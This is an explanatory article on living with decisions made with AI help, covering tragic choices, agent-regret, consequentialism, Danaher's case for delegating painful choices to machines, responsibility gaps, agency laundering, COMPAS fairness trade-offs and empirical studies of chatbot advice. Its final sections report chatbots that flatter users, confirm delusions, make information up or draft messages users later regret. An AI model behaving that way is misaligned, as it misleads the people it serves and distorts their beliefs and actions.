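# Living with decisions made with AI, and judging an AI's choices by their consequences

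## What it means to live with a decision, and to judge one by its consequences

A machine-assisted decision is one in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system advises, narrows the options or decides, while people or institutions remain answerable for using it. Doctors, benefits offices, armed forces and private individuals now make decisions this way. The first question about these decisions is whether the people who make them can live with them afterwards, and whether they ought to be able to. The second is how far a decision's results settle whether it was right. Philosophers worked on both questions well before anyone could ask them of a machine, and most of the vocabulary comes from philosophy.

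### A doctor with one ventilator

Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, who will each die without it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a physician in nearly this position and treats the ventilator decisions of the early COVID-19 pandemic as perhaps the standard example of a tragic choice.

The doctor has a duty to each patient. On most days she could fulfil both duties, but today she has only one ventilator, and thinking longer won't change that. She faces a tragic choice, which is a choice between moral claims that no option fully satisfies. Whichever patient she treats, she will fail to do something she owes. The moral remainder is what she still owes or regrets afterwards, even if she took the best option.

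Many hard choices are not tragic. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since lost his mind. He clearly should not, because the duty to prevent harm outweighs the duty to give things back. Unlike the doctor, he can still fulfill the duty he set aside, by returning the weapon later.

### Why something is left over

Bernard Williams (1929–2003), a British moral philosopher, explained the remainder in his essay *Ethical consistency* (1965) by comparing moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. He held that moral conflicts behave like conflicts of desire, in that the losing claim keeps some of its force. Danaher illustrates the point with a man who believes that he married on a Friday and that the date was 18 November 2017. When a calendar shows him that the date was a Saturday, he stops believing it was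 a Friday and has nothing to regret. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and on a fellowship in New York, he may go to Aruba, enjoy it, and still regret missing New York.

Part of what troubles the doctor may be a question of fact, such as how likely each patient is to survive. A good prediction from a machine can help her with that, as the calendar helped the husband. But once she knows the facts and still owes treatment to both patients, better prediction can't help her further.

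Many philosophers have denied that such conflicts are possible. Their best-known argument uses two principles. "Ought implies can" means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Under the agglomeration principle, someone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. If the doctor ought to treat the older patient and ought to treat the younger one, then by agglomeration she ought to treat both. But she cannot treat both, so by "ought implies can" she has no duty to. To avoid this contradiction, these philosophers conclude that she never had both duties.

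Williams avoided the contradiction by giving up agglomeration, the principle that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. He wrote that a person facing such a conflict thinks that she ought to do each thing, but does not think that she ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that agglomeration is the source of the problem but thinks that giving it up entirely goes too far, because ordinary reasoning needs it. For example, if a pacifist ought either to fight or to do alternative service, and ought not to fight, then he ought to do alternative service, but we cannot infer this without agglomeration. Beirlaen would therefore keep the principle for duties that a person can carry out together and drop it for the rest.

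That repair is not enough, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives another derivation that does not use agglomeration. Treating the younger patient means not treating the older one. If a duty to do something includes a duty to do whatever that thing brings about, then the doctor has a duty not to treat the older patient, whom she also has a duty to treat. Defenders of real conflict must either reject this principle as well or accept that one act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

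Williams's positive case rests less on logic than on what people feel. The doctor goes on feeling that she failed the patient who died, and Williams took such feelings seriously as signs of what she owed. Critics doubt that these feelings are good evidence. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain, but has done nothing wrong. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams still has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated. *How Should One Feel? (2002)*, a doctoral dissertation, defends the more radical view that a truly admirable person would feel no guilt, remorse or regret after a dilemma.

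Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Lisa Tessman as well as Williams, supplies something like the missing step. Danaher argues that human values do not reduce to one scale and that people are not interchangeable, so a benefit to the younger patient does not compensate the older one. Someone who doubts both premises may still be uncertain, and Danaher thinks this uncertainty alone will leave her wondering whether she made the right trade. This fallback is limited, because it explains why people will keep feeling a moral remainder but leaves open whether they owe anything.

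Still, a person can owe something without having done wrong, and recognizing this makes the disagreement much less sharp. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who breaks a minor promise to help a person in need. She acted rightly, but she should still make it up to the person she let down. Likewise, a doctor whose patient died owes the family an honest account, even if no one could have chosen better.

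### Harm without fault

Bernard Williams was interested in people who cause harm by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) recounts his example of a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A bystander would be distressed that the child had died, but the driver has the further thought that he killed the child. Williams calls what the driver feels agent-regret, the regret of a person who has caused a harm, even without fault, which a bystander would not feel. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes the driver as causally but not morally responsible for the death.

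Agent-regret is easy to confuse with guilt. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* distinguishes them by the thought each contains. Guilt includes admitting that one did something wrong or bad, and most writers agree that the driver has nothing like that to admit. Regret requires only the thought that things would have been better otherwise, so he can wish he had taken another road without finding fault in his driving.

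Wojtowicz's *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* discusses a real case from the journalist Alice Gregory. The sun blinded a driver, whom Gregory calls Patricia, and she hit and killed a motorcyclist. Friends kept telling her that it was just an accident. She could not stand hearing this, and wrote to the state's attorney asking him to put her in prison. Wojtowicz suggests that the friends' remark, though true, treated the death as a mere event, when Patricia had to live with having killed someone. Imprisoning her would at least have recognised that she acted, but it would also have branded her a wrongdoer, which Wojtowicz stipulates she was not.

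A doctor who relies, with good reason, on a machine's prediction that turns out to be wrong is in a similar position to the lorry driver. She could not have foreseen the harm, but she chose the treatment and gave it. If Wojtowicz is right, the obvious consolation, "it was the system", may comfort her very little.

### Standing by a decision, and being at ease with it

Standing by a decision is an everyday phrase and needs a working definition. A person stands by a decision when she

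- can give the reasons that decided it,
- still endorses it, given what she could have known at the time, and
- accepts the duties that follow if it goes wrong.

The first condition rules out reasons that the doctor thought of afterwards. If she simply followed a machine's ranking, the ranking was her reason, and she needs to be able to explain why she trusted it. She might say that it had a good record with patients like these. The second condition covers what she "could have known", which includes any fact that she could have checked and did not, but excludes anything she could only have learned afterwards.

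The duties in the third condition might include telling the family what happened, changing a procedure or paying compensation. Philosophers disagree about how far such duties go when nobody was at fault. Sussman and Jordan MacKenzie think that a faultless driver should put up with the resentment of those he has harmed, for their sake. Wojtowicz agrees that the driver must respond to them, but thinks that expecting him to put up with their resentment comes too close to treating him as a wrongdoer.

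A person can meet all three conditions and still grieve. Here, being at ease with a decision means being settled in the view that one decided acceptably, which is compatible with sorrow. A person has good reason to be at ease when she can stand by the decision, but people often feel at ease without good reason, or have good reason and still don't feel at ease.

The doctor who checked both patients' records, applied the hospital's published rule and spoke to the family is at peace with the decision and has good reason to be. A reckless motorist who happens to miss the pedestrians and drives home untroubled has no such reason. Patricia is the reverse case. If she was as blameless as Wojtowicz supposes, agent-regret was fitting, but she had no reason to think that she belonged in prison. In an example of MacKenzie's, a driver who is slightly drunk, without his glasses and not watching the road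 hits a child. He ought to be uneasy, and if he feels guilty, he has understood his situation.

Machines make it easier to end up in the reckless motorist's position. A confident ranking on a screen may calm a doctor who has not checked it, but her calm is no evidence that the ranking was good. Danaher also relies partly on this kind of relief in arguing for sometimes handing tragic choices to machines, so it matters a good deal whether the person relieved could have stood by the result.

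### Judging by consequences

Consequentialism is the view that whether a choice is right or wrong depends only on the value of its consequences. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures that value in well-being. A consequentialist would have the doctor compare the consequences of each option, perhaps in quality-adjusted life years. In this unit from health economics, a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health counts as less.

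She cannot know what will follow, so she has to work with the expected outcome: the average result of a choice, in which each possible result counts in proportion to its probability at the time of choosing. For results with values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose the 50-year-old has a 40 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator, and would then live another 25 years in full health. The 80-year-old has a 70 per cent chance, and would then live another 6 years in full health. The expected outcome is 0.4 × 25 = 10 years for the younger patient and 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 years for the older. The doctor treats the younger patient, who dies, as was more likely than not. The actual outcome is that both patients die. On these figures, the doctor can still endorse her choice because it had the better expected outcome.

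That result depends on counting years of life. If she counts lives instead, the same probabilities favour the older patient, by 0.7 to 0.4. Someone has to choose what to count before calculating, and if a machine ranks the patients, the people who built it have already made that choice.

Expected outcomes are the fairer test of whether a person chose well, since she controls the choice but not the luck. People do not always judge that way. The law, for example, typically punishes a dangerous driver more severely if he hurts someone. Philosophers call this moral luck, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* defines as any case in which luck makes a moral difference. Williams thought that ordinary blame follows results as well as intentions, and that a theory which denies this is less true to experience. Both measures matter when the doctor stands by her decision, because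 expected outcomes bear on whether she can endorse what she did and actual outcomes determine what she has to answer for.

Consequentialism fits badly with moral remainders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Williams imagines a ship's officer who saves as many lives as possible by using an oar to beat drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat. A fully consistent utilitarian would have to tell him that his anguish over this is irrational. A consequentialist might reply that the world goes better if officers are the kind of people who feel such anguish. But its usefulness is not why the officer feels it, and the entry is right that his response to what he did doesn't need that justification.

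Williams also objected that, for a consequentialist, it makes no difference in itself whether I bring about a result or let it come about by other means. It follows that it makes no difference in itself whether the doctor or a machine picks the patient, as long as the results are the same. Many people will find that hard to accept, and two further terms help explain why.

A decision-maker or procedure is legitimate when people have reason to accept its decisions even when they lose. The older patient's family might accept the result of a rule the hospital had published and opened to challenge, but reject the same result from a ranking nobody had told them about. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias raised this worry about machines that learn from experience, whose behavior their makers do not fix in advance.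 Philosophers still dispute whether these gaps are real.

### Adviser, filter, decider

How much of this falls on the doctor depends on the machine's role. A machine that advises her gives her information or a recommendation about options she can see for herself. It might estimate each patient's chance of survival and leave her to weigh the estimates. If she does weigh them, she decides for her own reasons.

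A filter narrows the options before the doctor sees them. Suppose the hospital's software lists the patients eligible for a ventilator and omits the 80-year-old. The doctor is then unaware of any tragic choice. She can explain why she treated the patient in front of her, but not why the other was not on the list. Filters are easy to overlook because a person still makes the final choice and may feel that she made the whole decision.

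When an AI is the decider, it selects an option and acts on it without anyone approving the particular case. People make their decisions earlier, when they choose to use the AI and set its goals, and those are the decisions they can stand by or fail to stand by. Designers of self-driving cars are in this position if they decide in advance whom a car should endanger in an unavoidable crash.

An AI's official role may differ from its role in practice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, and Danaher cites several studies of it. A hospital may call its software an adviser, but if tired doctors approve every recommendation within seconds, the software is making the decisions.

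A person who means to use a machine for a consequential choice, or who has to judge such a use afterwards, needs answers to these questions:

1. Before: is this a choice that I may hand over, wholly or in part?
2. Before and after: will the machine's involvement bring relief or regret to the people concerned, and will they have good reason for what they feel?
3. Before and after: how do the results compare with the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the machine?
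4. Before and after: if the results are good, could the choice still be wrong?
5. Before: do the people who may lose by the decision have reason to accept who makes it and how?
6. Before: how fast must the decision be, and how much time do people need if they are to stand by it?
7. Before: what must the person in charge understand, and be able to do, for human control to be worth having?
8. After: if someone comes to harm, who must explain it, put it right and pay for it?

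## When it is defensible to hand a painful choice to a machine

The doctor with one ventilator might well wish that someone else had to choose. Danaher thinks it is sometimes defensible for her to hand the choice to a machine, and that it can then be better for nobody to bear responsibility for the result. Most writers on AI treat such a responsibility gap as a defect to repair, and he offers his view as a moderate corrective. He bases it on three claims: tragic choices are common, people have three basic ways of coping with them, and machines reduce the drawbacks of one of those ways.

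### How common tragic choices are

Danaher follows Lisa Tessman in calling a moral conflict a dilemma only when a person cannot fulfil both duties and neither duty outweighs the other. If values do not reduce to one scale and people are not interchangeable, anyone with duties to several people and too little money or time to fulfil them all will keep facing dilemmas. His example is a donor who gives money to a deworming charity and so cannot give it to a local homelessness charity. She may be sure deworming does more good per dollar, but the homeless people still need help. He thinks only a moral ideologue, with a complete ranking of values, could avoid such choices altogether.

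The donor's case is a doubtful example of a tragic choice. If deworming does more good, one claim arguably outweighs the other, and by Tessman's definition the donor faces a conflict but not a dilemma, even if the choice leaves a moral remainder. Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices, but that limit excludes very little if every charitable gift and public budget counts as one.

### Three ways of coping

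Some people persuade themselves that there was no conflict. Danaher calls this illusionism, and his examples include people who say they care about the climate but keep taking international flights. Illusionism spares them distress and lets them act without brooding over every regret. But it depends on suppressing the truth, and it may fail if they keep being reminded of the conflict.

Some people delegate painful choices. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can accept an arbitrator's ruling in place of their own reasoning. A person can also delegate to a coin, which does no reasoning. Delegation moves the burden of choosing, ideally to someone who can bear it better and who has expertise or impartiality that the delegator lacks. But the burden can overwhelm whoever receives it. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at abusive posts all day so that other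 users don't have to see them. People who always delegate may also lose the ability to make moral judgements of their own.

The remaining way is to decide and live with the result, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. The decider exercises moral judgement and is honest about what was sacrificed. Danaher worries that when every option fails someone, critics can always blame the decider for not failing someone else instead. New technology adds to the danger because it is often unclear who controlled what. He cites the researcher M. C. Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zones" for cases where the human user of an automated driving system takes the blame for a crash, although users typically have no say in how such systems are designed.

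### What a machine changes

A machine can take over a choice, as the arbitrator does, but without agonising over it. Delegating to a machine therefore keeps the benefits of delegation and avoids one of its main drawbacks. (Present systems do not seem to suffer over their outputs, and Danaher says that his argument would not apply to any that did.) But if the hospital hands the choice to a machine, the doctor is relieved of her burden only if people accept that the choice was not hers to make and that they should not blame her for it afterwards. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is, and Danaher thinks that we should sometimes welcome this.

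The gap in responsibility may not need to be large, because he mostly wants to relieve people of blame and the expectation of it. Responsibility also includes explaining what happened and paying for the damage, and he suggests that insurance funds could compensate people harmed by a delegated decision.

The case of content moderators raises a similar doubt. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the paper in *Jotwell* (2022), suggests that algorithms could take over their work, and perhaps that of drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage, if the algorithms did it equally well. But much of the harm to moderators comes from the material itself. An algorithm would spare them that harm even if Facebook were fully responsible for all the algorithm's mistakes, so some of the relief that machines bring doesn't depend on a responsibility gap.

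Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and sets two conditions on delegating them. People should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and takes the moral trade-offs into account. They must also make enough decisions themselves to stay in practice as moral agents. He expects the right balance to differ between societies and between individuals.

### Would a lottery do as well?

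Someone who wants relief from choosing could draw lots. Danaher develops this objection from work by Perry and Zarsky on lotteries in the law. In one example, three sailors are on a raft that will sink under their combined weight, and two might survive if one goes overboard. Drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and nobody has to say whose life is worth more.

Danaher accepts lotteries for cases like the raft, and adds that computers are good at running large ones. But he thinks many public choices call for weighing competing claims. A health service that divides money among hospitals and treatments has many variables to consider, and although somebody will lose out however it divides the money, the claims are not all equal.

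This is a fair reply, but it narrows his case. Where claims are evenly balanced, a lottery offers much the same relief as a machine, and anyone can understand how it works. A machine is worth having only where the differences between claims ought to count, and then somebody has to say which ones count and how much. In a lottery, it would not matter that the older patient has a 70 per cent chance of survival and the younger patient 40. A hospital that finds this unacceptable has already begun to rank the two claims, and will have to defend its ranking.

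### Does the person who delegates keep the responsibility?

Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, objects more directly that people who delegate a choice to a machine remain fully responsible for it. In Danaher's variation on one of Di Nucci's examples, a hospital's managers let a machine divide resources among treatments for different illnesses, and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible if they had divided the resources themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, illustrate his view with clinicians who use an AI to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources. On this view, the clinicians are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial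 intelligence* similarly traces the ethical failures of AI to human design choices and arrangements for accountability.

Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when the resulting choice is blameworthy. The farmers did nothing wrong by going to the arbitrator, whatever the arbitrator decided. He adds that people who appreciate how tragic these choices are should be slow to blame anyone for delegating them. His boldest reply is that arguably nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice. If so, the managers have no such responsibility to keep.

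The comparison with the farmers is weaker than it looks, because they can ask the arbitrator to justify the ruling. When managers delegate to software, nobody defends the result unless the managers do. The boldest reply also undermines the case for delegating. If nobody deserves blame for resolving a tragic choice, then a doctor who decides for herself is already blameless and doesn't need the machine. Danaher answers that people blame her anyway, and he hopes machines will break the habit. Perhaps they will, but a hospital could also tackle the habit directly by publicly promising to defend any doctor who follows its rules.

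A modest version of Di Nucci's point therefore holds. People who delegate a tragic choice may deserve no blame for the outcome, but they still have to explain why they delegated it and on what terms. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) connects part of this dispute to a long-standing disagreement about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment.

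### Hiding behind the machine

A less scrupulous manager might delegate in order to have an excuse. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering. Someone obscures her moral responsibility by having a technology or process act for her, and lets it stop others from demanding an account when things go badly. One of their cases, recounted in the book chapter of the same title, is Facebook. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement aimed at users with anti-Semitic affiliations, and the system suggested further racist categories. Facebook promised to change its practices but denied responsibility, citing the complexity of its algorithms. Rubel and his co-authors object that the company controlled how it used those algorithms and made money from them. Delegating to a machine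 may be especially tempting, since a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, suggests that people shed guilt more easily this way than by delegating to a person.

Danaher replies that if a choice really is tragic, there is no responsibility worth laundering. This argument depends on his boldest reply to Di Nucci, and it would not help Facebook, which faced no dilemma because it had no duty to sell those advertisements. His procedural proposal is better. He says that before delegating a choice, people should ask openly whether it is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency.

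Such an open inquiry would catch much of the laundering, provided it also covers the causes of the shortage. A hospital board that refused to buy more ventilators last year may face a tragic choice this year that it helped to cause. Handing that choice to software does not excuse the board's earlier decision.

### When the machine makes the trade-off visible

The last objection Danaher considers is that machines make tragic choices harder to bear because they expose the trade-offs. It grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states used to guide bail and parole decisions by scoring how likely defendants and prisoners were to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the program gave black people false high-risk scores more often than white people. The program's creators and academics responded, and the debate showed that several reasonable measures of fairness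 cannot all be met at once.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. A program labels some people in each group "high risk". In both groups, it labels 80 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it labels do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
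| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of these labelled wrongly | 20% | 5% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person in group A who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to get it. To equalise that risk, the designers would have to make the label less reliable in one group than in the other, or let the program miss more of the reoffenders in one group. They can avoid this conflict only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never labels anyone who would not have reoffended.

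A judge can fudge this conflict without noticing. Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Danaher cites, see it as an advantage of algorithms that their designers have to make the compromise explicit. But if that is right, delegating a tragic choice to a machine could make it more painful, because the people who set up the machine have to face what they are giving up.

Danaher concedes that some systems have this effect but says others need not. Designers can build a system that combines many considerations into one output without showing how it weighs them, and some machine-learning systems already work this way. He says an opaque system may sometimes be preferable for tragic choices because it preserves the relief.

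### Relief that depends on not looking

This is the least convincing step in Danaher's argument, partly because it conflicts with his own limits. He wants people to delegate only when they are confident that the system engages with the moral trade-offs. To have any basis for that confidence, a hospital would have to find out how the system treats different patients, for example by running it on a few thousand past cases and counting who would have got a ventilator. But then the hospital would have seen the trade-off, at least in outline.

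Deliberate opacity also makes it hard to stand by a decision. A doctor who does not know how the system weighs age against the chance of survival can still say she followed it because it had a good record, but a good record means patients did well by some measure, and whoever picked that measure decided how to weigh one outcome against another. If the hospital chose an opaque system so that nobody would have to look at those trade-offs, it cannot use ignorance as an excuse afterwards, because it could have checked.

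Lang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act by which someone culpably worsens her own knowledge. They think a hospital does something like this when it adopts a "black box" system, whose workings even its programmers cannot interpret. But they think a hospital that refuses an accurate system also remains ignorant in another way, because it is left with ordinary human error and bias. They therefore accept opacity for the sake of accuracy. Danaher would sometimes choose opacity for the comfort it brings, which is hard to distinguish from illusionism, the way of coping he finds least attractive morally.

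He could answer that human judgement is opaque too. Doctors often rely on an overall impression of a patient that they never write down. But a family can question a doctor about her impression, and she can at least try to explain it.

A better version of the idea separates the people who set a rule from the people who apply it. The hospital's board can examine the trade-off, vote on it and publish the rule. The doctor then doesn't have to decide it again while two families wait. Her relief comes from not having to choose alone, so she would still feel it after reading the whole rule.

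### Replies since 2022

Before she reviewed the paper, Crootof had argued for closing accountability gaps in areas such as autonomous weapons. She welcomed the paper and expected to keep making that argument, though with more nuance.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, think there are more reasons to welcome responsibility gaps than Danaher recognises. They imagine a government choosing whether officials or an AI system should decide who receives financial aid, and assume both would make the same kinds of error equally often. An official who wrongly turns someone down becomes responsible for a wrong. This is bad for the official because blame and guilt may follow, and they argue that it is also bad in itself. Suppose a parent hears that her daughter and another young woman are in hospital after a fight that one of them wrongfully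 started. She should hope her daughter didn't start it, even if nobody will ever find out who did. If the AI system makes the error, the applicant still loses the money, but nobody has become a wrongdoer. They present this as one reason among others, and allow that it may be best to avoid responsibility gaps in most real cases.

The argument doesn't depend on dilemmas or distress, so it also applies to two racist recruiters who feel no guilt about rejecting black applicants. But anyone would want to replace those recruiters for the applicants' sake, so the example is weak evidence for replacing people to spare them from wrongdoing. The argument is also least convincing for the people Danaher had in mind, because if a doctor who makes the best available choice has done no wrong, a machine cannot save her from wrongdoing.

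Lang and colleagues borrow Danaher's term "responsibilisation" but want people to fill the gaps in responsibility. In their example, a radiologist suspects a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system, and the patient dies of the cancer. They think he is not to blame for the system's error, but that it would be wrong if nobody took responsibility for it. The hospital and its staff should explain the error and make amends, and the developers should anticipate and correct errors. Following Shlomo Cohen, they call this "forced supererogation", meaning that taking responsibility is especially praiseworthy, and declining it is wrong but not blameworthy.

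As they acknowledge, the radiologist did not face a tragic choice, so Danaher could accept all of this. But a family bereaved by a tragic choice needs an explanation just as much. The apology they draft for the radiologist is less persuasive, because it has him say he failed the patient. If he was right to defer, he can explain the death and be sorry for it without admitting fault.

*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) raises a problem for Danaher, though it does not discuss him. Kozlovski draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. For example, someone may be unable to say whether a career in accountancy or music would be better, even if accountancy paid an extra $500 a year. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have settled the choice.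 She can decide only by committing herself to one of the values at stake, which gives her a new reason to choose. An AI could pick for her, but she would lose the chance to make that commitment.

This is persuasive about careers but much less so about ventilators, because a patient's life should not depend on what sort of person the doctor wants to be. However, Kozlovski also applies the idea to societies, which must decide whether to give priority to the people who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. Applied this way, the idea gives a hospital's board a good reason to choose its own rule.

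Relieving the doctor also does not help a patient who never agreed to the arrangement. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "consent gap", in which no identifiable consent authorises what a robot physically does. A hospital could create a similar gap if it let software rank patients without telling them, and some people would find the ranking undignified even if they had been told.

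### A test for a hospital board

A board could ask six questions before it lets software allocate ventilators. If any answer is no, it should leave the choice to people or to a lottery.

1. Is the choice unavoidable, with a serious claim on each side?
2. Do the claims differ enough that a lottery would be wrong?
3. Can the board say what trade-off the system makes, and has it agreed to it?
4. Does the system predict accurately for patients like these?
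5. Will a named person explain the result to those who lose, and review it?
6. Will staff still make enough hard decisions to stay good at them?

Take the two patients again. The board's staff ring the neighbouring hospitals, and none has a ventilator to spare, so the choice is unavoidable.

The board thinks a lottery would be wrong when one patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving and the other has 40, but it also knows that such estimates are rough. So it decides that the software should treat chances within ten percentage points of each other as equal, and draw lots.

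The third question takes longest to answer. The software can count either expected years of life, which favours the 50-year-old, or lives, which favours the 80-year-old. Suppose the board votes to count lives, because it does not want older people to lose out merely for having fewer years left, and publishes the rule and the reason.

To check accuracy, the board looks at whether about 70 in every 100 past patients survived when the software gave them a 70 per cent chance of survival. It repeats the check separately for older patients and for disabled patients. As the COMPAS dispute showed, the board may not be able to equalise every kind of error between groups, and will then have to decide which kind matters most. If the software is unreliable for people over 75, the board should stop here and ask doctors to decide.

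The board then names a senior doctor to speak to the families and review each case. It also has staff work through several old cases a year without the software so that they stay in practice.

By this point the board has delegated little. The software estimates each patient's chance of survival and applies a rule that people chose. The doctor at the bedside no longer has to choose between her patients, which is the relief Danaher wanted for her. But someone still has to tell the younger patient's family that the hospital had a ventilator and gave it to somebody else.

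## What studies show about relief, regret and responsibility after using AI

Danaher's case for delegating painful choices assumes that people who delegate them will feel relieved. Psychologists and economists can test whether people do feel relieved, whether they regret what they did with a machine's help, and whether they feel less responsible for it. It is harder to find out whether anyone's relief is deserved, because most studies record only what people did or how they felt.

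Choices about one's own life are the simplest to study, since the person who takes the advice also lives with the result.

### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025 the institute recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. Eight of the nine groups then spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The control group talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants returned and reported how they were and whether they had followed the advice.

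Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received tips about hobbies. So the higher figure may partly reflect people's general readiness to do what a chatbot suggests, or to tell researchers that they did.

The researchers created the eight groups by using two versions of each of three instructions to the model. They varied how much the instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether they included the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. Only the personal details made a reliable difference to how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The effect was small, but Luettgau and colleagues think it could be larger with a commercial chatbot, which can draw on months of earlier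 conversations.

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62 per cent followed the chatbot's advice. This may be reasonable, since good advice about a serious problem is worth following. But someone who means to stand by a decision has more to check when more is at stake, and the 62 per cent figure doesn't show whether people checked the advice before following it. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to do as it suggested, although this is only a correlation.

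The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but that difference had gone by the follow-up. Participants whose chatbot had their personal details did a little better at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group.

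People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who ignored it. However, the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so the gain may have little to do with the personal advice. Someone ready to change her life may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better two weeks later. The averages also did not mask a group harmed by the advice, since roughly 6 to 8 per cent of people in every condition got measurably worse on short tests for depression and anxiety.

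Every participant in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. Each person had one conversation with one model, which is now old, and nobody verified what people said they had done. The researchers also used a filter to replace harmful replies. They estimate that 22 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The results therefore provide little evidence about someone in distress who talks to an unfiltered chatbot every night.

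The researchers did not measure regret. Their closest question was whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers. But this is a poor measure of regret, because someone who leaves a bad job on a chatbot's advice may feel worse for months and never regret it, while someone else may feel fine only because they have not yet found out that the advice was wrong. The trial gives good evidence that people act on chatbots' advice about their own lives, but almost none about whether they later regret doing so.

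### Regret over messages that the AI wrote

Regret does appear in a study of ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic.

They were looking for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose someone values a local forest but has no time to write to the council about a plan to clear it. If she asks an AI to draft her comment and the draft doesn't reflect her position, her beliefs and values are intact but her action is not really hers.

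It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to lead to distortion. One version of Claude discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In the table, the rate for severe distortion of beliefs matches the 0.076 per cent that Sharma and colleagues report, and the other rates come from Anthropic's summary of their work.

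| What may be distorted | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes information up | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

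The mild cases, such as a user who asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the decision for herself, are little cause for concern. The ratings are rough. On a sample of the conversations that people also rated, the model's ratings were within one level of theirs more than 95 per cent of the time, but one level separates mild from moderate. The difference between subjects is more reliable. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

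The researchers then found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 1 in 5,600. Typically, someone had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it at once. They wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition, and some reported that the other person had rejected or blocked them.

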